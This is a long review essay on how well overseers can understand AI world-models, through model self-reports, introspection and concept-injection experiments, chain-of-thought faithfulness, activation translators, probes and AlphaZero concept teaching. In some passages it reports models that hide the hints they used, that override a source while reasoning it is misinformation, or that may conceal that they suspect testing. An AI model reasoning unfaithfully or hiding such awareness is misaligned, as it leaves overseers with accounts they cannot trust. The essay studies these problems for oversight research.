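Even if each person has a single world-model, they don't understand all of it equally well. A woman might choose a film, correct a sentence in her son's homework and explain to him how a bicycle works. The table shows what she could probably tell us about each, based on the experiments on film choice, grammar and bicycles. It also shows what an overseer would have if they understood an AI system's world-model as well as she understands each of these things.

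| Task | What she can tell us | What the overseer would have |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a film | Roughly how much each attribute mattered to her, but often not how she combined them | A rough list of the main influences on the system's choices |
| Judging grammar | Whether a sentence sounds right, but few of the rules | Reliable answers with almost no reasons |
| Explaining a bicycle | A fluent explanation that may put the chain in the wrong place | A fluent explanation with mistakes that nobody has noticed |

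For grammar, the threshold is so low that a completely unreadable neural network could meet it. For bicycles, she may not meet the accuracy requirement herself, so matching her wouldn't be enough. The standard "as well as we understand our own" requires a useful amount of understanding only for the film, and even there the amount is modest.

The human standard is coherent but incomplete, because it has no definite meaning until someone names a test. "As fit as the average adult" has the same problem, since it could refer to running a mile or lifting a suitcase.

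### A version that can be tested

One way to restate the human standard is that a description of an AI system's world-model is good enough in a specified domain if its coverage and accuracy at least match those of people's accounts of their own judgements in that domain, and if someone other than the describer has confirmed this.

A description of an AI system has high coverage if it mentions most of what drives the system's outputs, and high accuracy if its statements match measurements of what the system uses. Suppose a system prices homes, and a description says that it relies mostly on size, then on the kitchen, then on traffic. Testers change these features one at a time and find that they account for 60% of the variation in prices, while the brightness of the photographs accounts for the rest. The description's coverage is 60%, and its accuracy is high if the three features matter as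 much as it says. A description that mentioned all four features but ranked traffic first would have complete coverage but poor accuracy.

A commenter on *Research Agenda* noted that people know at once, without working through a proof, that a large box won't fit inside a smaller one. The commenter thought that an AI system's world-model could also be unreadable on the inside, provided that something could translate it into words or pictures, and Ruthenis agreed that such a model might count as "symbolic enough". But the commenter worried about partial translations, and coverage matters because it measures how partial a translation is.

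To set the threshold, researchers would have to measure people in the same way. So far they have measured accuracy but not coverage, because the experimenters in the studies of homes and films gave everyone the list of attributes. Researchers could measure coverage by asking people what influenced their choices before showing them any list, then checking how much of the variation in those choices the named factors explain.

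The sports experiments by Wong and colleagues suggest a way to score a description. The researchers wrote theirs as a readable program, compared its answers with people's, and used the agreement between two halves of the participants to estimate how closely a good description could match. Testers could expect a much closer match for an AI system that always gives the same answer to the same question. They would also have to change the inputs and look for cases where rival descriptions disagree, since the wormhole data show that a good match isn't enough.

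The requirement that someone else confirm the description comes from the second half of Ruthenis's footnote, where Ruthenis asks for confidence that the understanding is accurate. This requirement makes the restated standard stricter than a simple comparison with people, who seldom have anyone check their accounts of themselves. The checker should use cases that the describer didn't pick. Someone who had sketched the wormhole maze and then checked the sketch against their own memory would probably have found no errors.

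Coverage will always be harder to establish than accuracy, because testers can only vary the features they think of. If the features in a description explain 60% of the variation in prices, the testers know something is missing, but they may never think to vary the photographs. And a feature that matters in one case out of 10,000 would hardly change the percentage.

The restated standard also applies only where people have a world-model of their own. They have one for homes, sentences and bicycles, so researchers could measure how well they understand it. But nobody has a working world-model of how to upload a mind, so in that domain "as well as we understand our own" doesn't set any threshold. Ruthenis wants the external world-model mainly for problems of this kind. Overseers could take a threshold from the nearest human experts, such as neuroscientists, or base it on how much damage a mistake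 would do, but then it would no longer come from a comparison with people's understanding of their own minds.

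## What AI systems can report about themselves

A language model will give reasons for a choice as readily as a person will, and asking for them takes much less work than examining billions of numbers. But a model trained on human writing can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice, whether or not it is the real one. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurate these reasons are, using the method that Morris and colleagues had used on people. Adam Morris worked on both studies.

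### Macbeth's taste in condos

The researchers began by giving two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between options of a different kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100 to set how much the character liked or disliked each attribute of the options, such as a condo's size or ceiling height. They then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on 50 of each character's choices. The training examples showed which option the character chose but not the weights.

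The models learned the preferences well. When they made new choices for the characters, the attribute weights calculated from those choices correlated at 0.84 (GPT-4o) and 0.87 (GPT-4o-mini) with the intended weights. In separate conversations, the researchers told the models to imagine making such a choice and to report how heavily they were weighing each attribute. These conversations did not include the models' choices, so the models could not work out the answer from them.

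GPT-4o's reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights it actually used in making the characters' choices. The correlation was only 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, which had not been trained on those choices, so common sense about what buyers like explains very little of the result. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new characters for whom they had instilled no preferences, so the models had to rely on their existing assumptions about what characters such as Jean Valjean would like.

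| | Before training in self-report | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instilled preferences | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instilled preferences | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, preferences nobody instilled | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, preferences nobody instilled | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The reports accounted for 55% of the variation in GPT-4o's instilled preferences, up from 29%. The improvement on preferences nobody had instilled matters more for safety, because the preferences that worry an overseer are unlikely to be ones someone deliberately instilled and recorded.

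### Are the models as accurate as people?

The trained models' scores look much like the human ones, which ranged from 0.57 for films to 0.86 for homes. This similarity doesn't confirm Plunkett and colleagues' suggestion that models can report their weights about as accurately as people can, because people had to report nine weights and the models only five. The models had also studied correct answers, which the people did not receive.

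The two sets of correlations also measure different things. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged them, whereas Plunkett and colleagues calculated a single correlation across all the weights for all 100 characters. Suppose three attributes have true weights of 20, 40 and 60 for both condos and refrigerators, and a model reports 10, 20 and 30 for condos and 60, 80 and 100 for refrigerators. The correlation is a perfect 1 for each product, but only 0.375 when all six pairs of numbers are pooled. Pooling can also raise a model's score, for example if its reports reflect which characters have mostly positive weights but not which attributes those characters care about most. The same reports could therefore score higher or lower if they were scored the way the human reports were.

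GPT-4o scored 0.46 before it had any training in self-report. This score is the closest counterpart to the human results, since nobody had instilled the preferences it was reporting. But the people in the human study reported their own tastes, while GPT-4o reported what it assumed about a character in a novel, and anybody who knew the novel might have guessed much the same.

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they also did not test whether the models introspect. Training a model on Macbeth's choices might have made it both pick small condos and describe Macbeth as liking them, without the model ever examining how it decides. The human study left a similar doubt about whether people introspect.

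### What would count as introspection

Two definitions of introspection in AI appeared in the summer of 2025. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) proposed the looser one in June, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped to cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini's account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan concluded that Gemini was imitating what human writers say, and did not count its account as introspection.

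They did accept a case involving a language model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks its next word. Gemini could not look up the setting, but when the temperature was low, it correctly estimated so, citing its consistent and unsurprising answers. This met the definition because the temperature had affected the text, which had then affected the estimate.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, August 2025) replies that this standard is too easy to meet. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly say that he has a fever, but he has not introspected, because anybody could have read the thermometer. The paper proposes that an AI system introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider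 could use with the same amount of computation or less.

They then tested four models from OpenAI and Google on the temperature task. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. A model was no better at judging its own temperature than another model that saw the same instructions and sentence, and both did no better than chance.

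Under the stricter definition, oddly, a self-report could stop being introspective because an engineer invented an easier way to get the same information. Overseers care about this comparison between self-reports and other sources, though philosophers may find the consequence unsatisfactory. The comparison also resembles Nisbett and Wilson's test for people, which is whether someone's account of a choice is more accurate than an observer's guess. A report that fails the test can still be useful, just as the thermometer is, but an overseer who can get the same information another way has little reason to rely on the report.

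If training in self-report taught a model to introspect, the model should benefit more from training about itself than another model would from the same training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* with thousands of small experiments on real conversations. In one, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code with a function whose two parameters were named max and min. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. The names had evidently misled it, since it misstated the range in only 1 of 30 attempts when the researchers renamed the parameters a and b.

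The researchers turned such results into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer these questions about themselves and about each other. In both cases, the other model did as well as the model itself. Training made the models better at predicting their own behaviour, but apparently by teaching them facts about it that any other model could learn. An earlier study by Felix Binder and colleagues found that fine-tuned models could predict their own outputs better than other models could, so larger models may have an advantage that these two lack.

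Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. The explanations helped weak models predict what the explained model would do, but misled strong models because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

### Inserting a concept

A more direct test is to change something inside a model and see whether the model can report the change. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). The test relies on activations, the numbers that a network calculates while it processes a particular text. To find the pattern of activations for "bread", Lindsey asked the model to tell him about bread, recorded its activations, and subtracted the average of those it produced for other words. He then added the remaining pattern to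 the activations in one layer of the network during an unrelated conversation:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original set of activations, v is the pattern for the concept, and α controls how strongly the researcher inserts it.

Lindsey told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. In one trial, he inserted a pattern taken from text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 immediately answered that it noticed something and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have given the answer away. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect anything.

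Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. That dependence must run inside the network, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not just produce a word that the researcher has made more likely. His experiments test the first three conditions directly but offer only indirect evidence for the fourth. To check whether the inserted patterns just make the model say yes, he also inserted them before unrelated questions whose right answer was no, and the model did not say yes any more often.

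Even the successful reports may be partly invented. For example, Opus 4.1 described one inserted concept as standing out unnaturally, but the experiment doesn't show that this description was accurate. In another experiment, Lindsey put a random word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Usually it apologised and called the word an accident. But if he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared, the model often said the word was intentional and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. People in the choice blindness experiments similarly explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The model's error is more understandable, though, because Lindsey had planted evidence of the intention in its activations.

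### Something has changed, and it is an apple

In March 2026, Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test on two large models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*). They inserted 821 concepts at different layers. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across layers, excluding incoherent answers.

| | Said that it detected something | Named the right concept |
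|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 4% to 54% | 1% to 14% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% to 32% | 1% to 13% |

Neither model claimed to detect anything when the researchers had inserted nothing. But when the models named the wrong concept, it had little to do with the inserted one. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald think the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then fill in a typical noun. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often know they prefer something but have to guess why.

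Two further experiments support this. When the researchers put the concept word into the models' side of the conversation beforehand, the models named the concept correctly much more often but detected the insertion only slightly more often. When the researchers stopped inserting the pattern just before Qwen began to answer, the model became far worse at naming the concept. Some of the correct answers may therefore come from the pattern pushing the model towards the word rather than from the model recognising it.

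The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence of detection than it seems. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say it had received one itself. Even at a layer without this problem, injections led it to claim in 29% of answers that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still think it detects something. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections also made small models more likely to answer yes to factual questions, which invalidates a yes-or-no test of detection. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), models also cannot reliably tell a change to their activations from a manipulation of the text they are given, so an odd prompt might also lead them to report an injected thought.

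Other results are more encouraging. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across many wordings of the question. They traced the ability to several parts of the network that work together, and concluded that it arises mainly in the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Models also seem to detect more than they report. Removing the pattern of activations that makes a model refuse requests improved detection by about 50%, and adding a specially trained pattern improved it by about 75%. Compatibly with this, Lederman and Mahowald found that even when their models answered no, the odds of a yes were often 10 to 1,000 times higher in the middle layers than when nothing had been inserted, then fell in the later layers. Similarly, some of the people who defended a swapped photograph had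 noticed the swap but not mentioned it.

A model that could report tampering to its overseer would be useful even if it could not identify what had changed. But for anyone looking for the cause of a bad decision, a wrong guess about what changed, such as "apple", is worse than no answer.

### Two routes to 95

Concept insertion puts a model in a state it would not normally be in. Arithmetic is a more natural case, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers used a readable substitute for parts of the network to trace which internal features led to the answer.

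The model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One route estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other uses only the last digits, and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither route is enough alone, but if the estimate puts the answer between 88 and 97, it must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

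When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens to get 95. The arithmetic is correct, but the network did not compute the answer this way. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, but during training had to find its own method of adding, which nobody had described.

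The model's answer is understandable, since someone who asks how to get 95 may just want a method that works. Many adults who add 36 and 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1 might also describe the carrying method taught in school if a child asked. But an overseer who relied on the answer to predict the model's errors would look for mistakes in carrying, which the network does not do. A correct explanation of the mathematics can therefore be useless as evidence of what happened inside the model.

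### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This has an advantage over an explanation given afterwards because the reasoning can help produce the answer. Each word a model writes becomes part of the text from which it produces the next. A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, which Ericsson and Simon considered the most reliable kind of human report.

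Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is not enough to explain an answer without further checks. They think a chain of thought is a faithful explanation only if its steps affect the answer and the answer depends on those steps rather than on something else. The chain must also mention every cause that matters, though it need not include every calculation. They require the steps to be sound as well, but less strictly, because a faithful chain may report reasoning that really was bad.

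A model might be asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. The third side is 13, so the perimeter is 30. If the question includes a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, the model may work through all the steps, answer 32 and never mention the hint. A model may also write that the third side is 16, then use 13 a few lines later without comment. Its answer is then right but does not follow from what it wrote.

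Barez and colleagues report that when a question included a hint that gave an answer, two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged using it about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. Some critics think these tests exaggerate the problem, because a chain of thought can leave out the hint and still describe real reasoning. But as in the stockings example, such an account is of little use to an overseer because it omits what changed the answer.

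Later work has examined when the written reasoning matters. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the written steps to see whether they affect what follows, and concludes that this depends on the difficulty of the task. That makes sense, since a model can answer some easy questions without writing out any steps. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), the more uncertain a model was about its answer, the less well the answer matched the written reasoning. The correlation between uncertainty and mismatch ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and sets of questions. The mismatch had no consistent link with whether the answer was correct. An overseer therefore can't assume that the reasoning behind a correct answer is faithful, and should be most careful when the model is unsure, which is also when people are most likely to ask for its reasons.

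A chain of thought can also reveal a problem without making it obvious. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the reasoning three models wrote when their task required them to stick to a source text they tended to resist. In 65% of Claude Sonnet's cases, the reasoning argued that the source was misinformation, and the output then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful 81% of the time. The study treats Claude's pattern as the more dangerous failure because it looks like responsible caution to someone who reads only the reasoning. But a reader who also has the original instruction can see what went wrong from Claude's reasoning and not from GPT-4o's.

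### Turning activations into English

A newer method bypasses what a model chooses to write and translates its activations directly. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how it works. Researchers at Anthropic make two copies of the model they want to study. They train one copy to turn a set of activations into a few short pieces of English, and the other to turn the English back into activations. The closer the result is to the original, the better the score. In symbols, where h is the original, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average over many sets of activations:

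score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a system that always returns the average scores 0. The versions for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 score between about 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the error is 30% of the error from always returning the average.

Translating a model's activations into text has led to discoveries. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, which led researchers to training examples where someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In another case, the translation at the end of a line of verse showed that Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the translation, turned both versions back into activations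 and added the difference to the model. It then ended the next line with "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the activations contained the planned word and that the word affected what the model wrote.

Šekrst and Geld object that a high score shows only that the English identifies the right activations, not that it describes them correctly. A guest told to look for the surgeon in the red tie can find the right man even if he is a dentist. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the method's inventors warned that nothing in the training forces the translations to be faithful. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an earlier system of this kind whose descriptions identified the right activations among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Its developer took this as a sign that the cycle of translating and reconstructing worked,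 not that the descriptions were good.

A more basic worry is that a translation may just rephrase the text the model is reading, while barely using the activations. Researchers have tested this on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word but never say it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), translations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of the points in the text where they were tried. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues translated the difference between such a model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models they tried. A system that only rephrased the text would not find a word that isn't there, although it might guess some words from the hints. Translations can therefore contain information that a model leaves out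 of its text, at least when it has been trained to leave out one specific thing.

### Knowing what would change the answer

Overseers usually want to know more than which concepts are present, so Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help anyone predict what a model will do. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, such as renaming max and min to a and b, and asked how likely the edit was to substantially change another model's behaviour. Sometimes Opus saw only the conversation, and sometimes it could also use one of three tools that read the other model's activations, one of which translates them into English.

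No version of any tool made a statistically significant difference to Opus's performance on 1,294 questions about Gemma. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how each tool was used.

The translations usually mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behaviour it affected, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the translations described a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Secret words are easier to find because they stand out from the rest of the conversation. In ordinary cases, the cause is already in the prompt with everything else, and the difficulty is knowing which part mattered.

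The experiment put the tools at a disadvantage because Opus could read activations but not alter them. Altering them would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Some of the results may also be impossible to predict with any method. Still, the researchers found little sign that the translations had been necessary, even in their best-known successes. They described four behaviours from the original study to older Claude models, without revealing the causes, and asked for five guesses at the cause of each. The cause that the translations had uncovered was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, and usually in every attempt.

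When an overseer can edit the prompt, as in the example with max and min, running the experiment is more reliable than asking the model or translating its activations. Translation tools matter most when no such experiment is available. For instance, Anthropic used them in its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but did not say so, which no edit to the prompt can establish with certainty. Šekrst and Geld point out that even when a translation correctly tracks the difference between tests and real use, the model may be responding to something else that differs between them, such as how artificial the wording is.

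## Reading an AI world-model from the outside

Besides asking a model questions or editing its prompts, an overseer can examine its internals in ways that nobody can examine a living brain. Researchers can read every parameter of a neural network, meaning every number that training has set. They can run the same input a thousand times and get exactly the same calculation. They can change one activation partway through, leave everything else alone and see how the output changes.

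This access has not brought understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare researchers to a biologist who knows the reactions in every cell but can't explain how the body works. The numbers don't come with labels, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

### A board inside a language model

The usual tool for this is a probe, a small program that researchers train to read one fact from a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is a weighted sum:

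estimate = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers fit w and b on cases where they know the right answer, then test the probe on new ones.

In a well-known early example, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to tell from the model's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. The probes worked only when they were small neural networks.

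A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not the disc's colour, so the label for a black disc changes with every move. Once the researchers used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were accurate too. Critics of the artificial grammar studies had likewise complained that psychologists asked people about rules when those people were using something else.

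A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. To rule this out, Li and colleagues altered the activations until their probes' output showed a board with one square changed, then checked which moves the model predicted. Its predictions fitted the altered board, although the moves in its input led to a different one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would accept this as a representation of the board. They require that a pattern of activations carry information about a thing, that the model use that information, and that researchers be able to make the model mistake the thing in a predictable way by altering the pattern. The last requirement is the hardest to meet by luck, because researchers have to predict a specific error.

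*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to several larger language models and reported further evidence that they form a representation of the board. It is less clear how robust these representations are. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* reports that behavioural tests have cast doubt on what the probes seem to show, but argues that a model may also fail such a test because the test didn't bring out everything it can do.

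### Where is the ball?

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) moves from Othello, with its tidy squares and exact rules, to Atari games. It applies the same methods to IRIS and DIAMOND, two neural networks that learn to predict a game's next screen. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Zhang took the true positions from the game's memory and trained linear probes to recover them from 10,000 screens. The table gives each probe's R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

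| Probe reads from | Ball, left to right | Ball, up and down | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The raw screen | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are the least informative, because a probe can read both directly from the screen without any model. Only the ball results show that the networks computed something themselves, and the probes recovered the ball's height rather poorly. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, the probes found the ball almost perfectly.

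Zhang then pushed the activations of IRIS along the direction the probe had found, the same way Lindsey inserted concepts into Claude. The further Zhang pushed, the more the model's predictions changed, with correlations of about 0.97. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions. But the experiment measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved right when it should have. A big enough push in almost any direction would probably change the predictions. The Othello experiment is stronger evidence, because the researchers knew in advance which moves should become legal.

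A world-model can represent the current state accurately and still mispredict the effects of an action. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) reports this result in a test with a simulated running cheetah. Probes could read both the current state and the real effects of an action from three versions of a world-model. But when the models predicted those effects five steps ahead, they did worse than if they had predicted no effect at all. The predicted changes were too large and in the wrong direction. An overseer who probed only the current state would not have found this problem in any of the three.

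### Copying a correction and writing one

A world-model feeds its own predictions back in as input, so one mistake leads to others. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single correction to the activations would last. They used three world-models, including DIAMOND, on three tasks: the survival game Crafter, the platform game CoinRun, and balancing a pole on a cart. Each model predicted four frames, received one correction, and then predicted eight more without further correction.

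For one kind of correction, the researchers ran the model on the real screen, recorded its activations and copied them over the mistaken ones. This improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, although the benefit often faded. In CoinRun, for example, one model's terrain accuracy rose from 72.2% to 96.4%, but eight steps later it had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% for the uncorrected model.

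The researchers also tried ten methods that construct the correction from patterns in earlier examples. Two of them ran a probe in reverse, working back from what the screen should show to the activations. The copied correction matched or beat all ten methods in eight of the nine combinations. For DIAMOND playing Crafter, copying improved later predictions by an average of 10.76 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for the best of the ten methods.

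The comparison slightly favored copying, which requires the real screen, while the other ten methods had to work without it. But an overseer trying to correct a false belief in a world-model would usually have the same limitation as those ten methods, with a statement of what is true but no existing activations to copy. Researchers can often tell what a network represents well before they can change that representation.

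### Lessons from AlphaZero

So far, people already had the concepts they were looking for. Ruthenis wants a world-model mainly for knowledge that nobody has yet, and chess is a good test of whether people can get such knowledge out of a network. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself to play far better than any human without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that probes could still read many human chess concepts from it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2025) looked for the concepts that humans lack.

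AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it preferred with lines it had considered and rated lower. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, and that it would show up as a direction v in the activations on which the preferred line scored higher at every step t:

v·z⁺(t) > v·z⁻(t)

Here z⁺ stands for the activations in the preferred line and z⁻ for those in the inferior one. When a plan seemed designed to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Many directions satisfy these conditions, so they favoured those with the fewest non-zero entries.

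This produced many candidates, most of them useless. To find those worth teaching, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the finished program, trained it on positions that exemplified a concept, and tested it on other positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human grandmasters' games could account for those concepts as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games could, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

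The pupils were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero would have chosen.

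| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. They think players at this level look for such moves anyway, which is plausible, though a player who starts at 0 out of 12 could still improve by looking harder for them.

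### What the grandmasters could say

The method yields a direction and some example positions for each concept but no written description, so nobody could tell the players what the concepts were. The players called the ideas "clever" and "not natural", and one found a solution "very complicated".

The grandmasters could explain individual moves much better. One said that a quiet queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared a surprising pawn advance on the other side of the board. The researchers could also explain individual moves. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put the bishop on a natural square, whereas AlphaZero first used it to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to that same square. This seemingly pointless detour exposes Black's king, so White can soundly sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved.

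Anyone who plays chess can follow that explanation. But when the researchers tried to say what the puzzles for this concept had in common, they described tactical motifs that exploit the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, which could apply to a lot of good chess. They admit that the common element is unclear. They also mapped this concept's links to concepts people already have, such as controlling space, which narrows it down but doesn't define it.

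The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), mentions players who named AlphaZero's move and then chose another. These players saw the move but judged it differently from AlphaZero. The preprint also reports that strengthening a concept's direction in the activations changed how AlphaZero played, so the directions do more than help researchers sort puzzles.

The study may meet the human standard in one sense. Strong players can't fully explain their own feel for a position, so a grandmaster who has picked up a new feel from AlphaZero may understand it about as well as the rest of what he or she knows. The puzzles also gave an outside check on what the grandmasters had learned. But this is the same low threshold that grammar sets, and the grandmasters' answers still differed from AlphaZero's more than half the time. The study does not meet the version of the standard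 that requires a description with measured coverage and accuracy, because there is no description of the concepts to score. An overseer taught this way could pass the knowledge on only by setting more puzzles.

### World-models written as programs

One way to avoid having to turn activations into statements is to build the world-model out of statements. In *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a language model is given less than a minute of video game play and writes hundreds of short Python programs, each describing one regularity. One regularity might be that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing left on a platform moves the player left at a speed of 2.

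Each program gives a probability to every possible next state of an object. The system combines them by raising each probability to the power of that program's weight and multiplying:

P(next state) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose one program with a weight of 1 gives the player an 80% chance of moving and a 20% chance of standing still, and another with a weight of 2 gives 40% and 60%. Moving gets 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128 and standing still gets 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.072, so the combined model puts the chance of moving at 64%. The system adjusts the weights to fit its observations and deletes programs with very small weights.

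The resulting models can run to more than 4,000 lines. A planning program used one of them to collect the key in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is notoriously hard for AI systems. A standard learning method had still scored nothing after 20 million steps of practice. The planner did less well at Pong, losing games to 21 by an average of about 12 points. It still did better than every rival that had equally little practice, and the standard method took more than a million steps to overtake it.

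*One Life to Learn* describes a similar system, OneLife, which learns from a single run through a version of Crafter without goals or rewards to guide it. Each of its laws has a condition that determines when it applies and an effect on a small part of the world, such as where a zombie moves next. OneLife predicted the game better than PoE-World in 16 of 23 test scenarios.

Neither PoE-World nor OneLife has to recognise objects in an image. PoE-World relies on separate software to turn each screen into a list of objects, and the researchers had to repair that software by hand for each game. For OneLife, the researchers rebuilt Crafter so that the position and condition of everything in it are available as text, which means that objects such as zombies are already identified. Neural networks such as DIAMOND predict the images in Crafter, but no one can read their rules as easily as OneLife's.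 The recognition that PoE-World and OneLife leave out is also what people can't explain about themselves, such as how they recognise a face.

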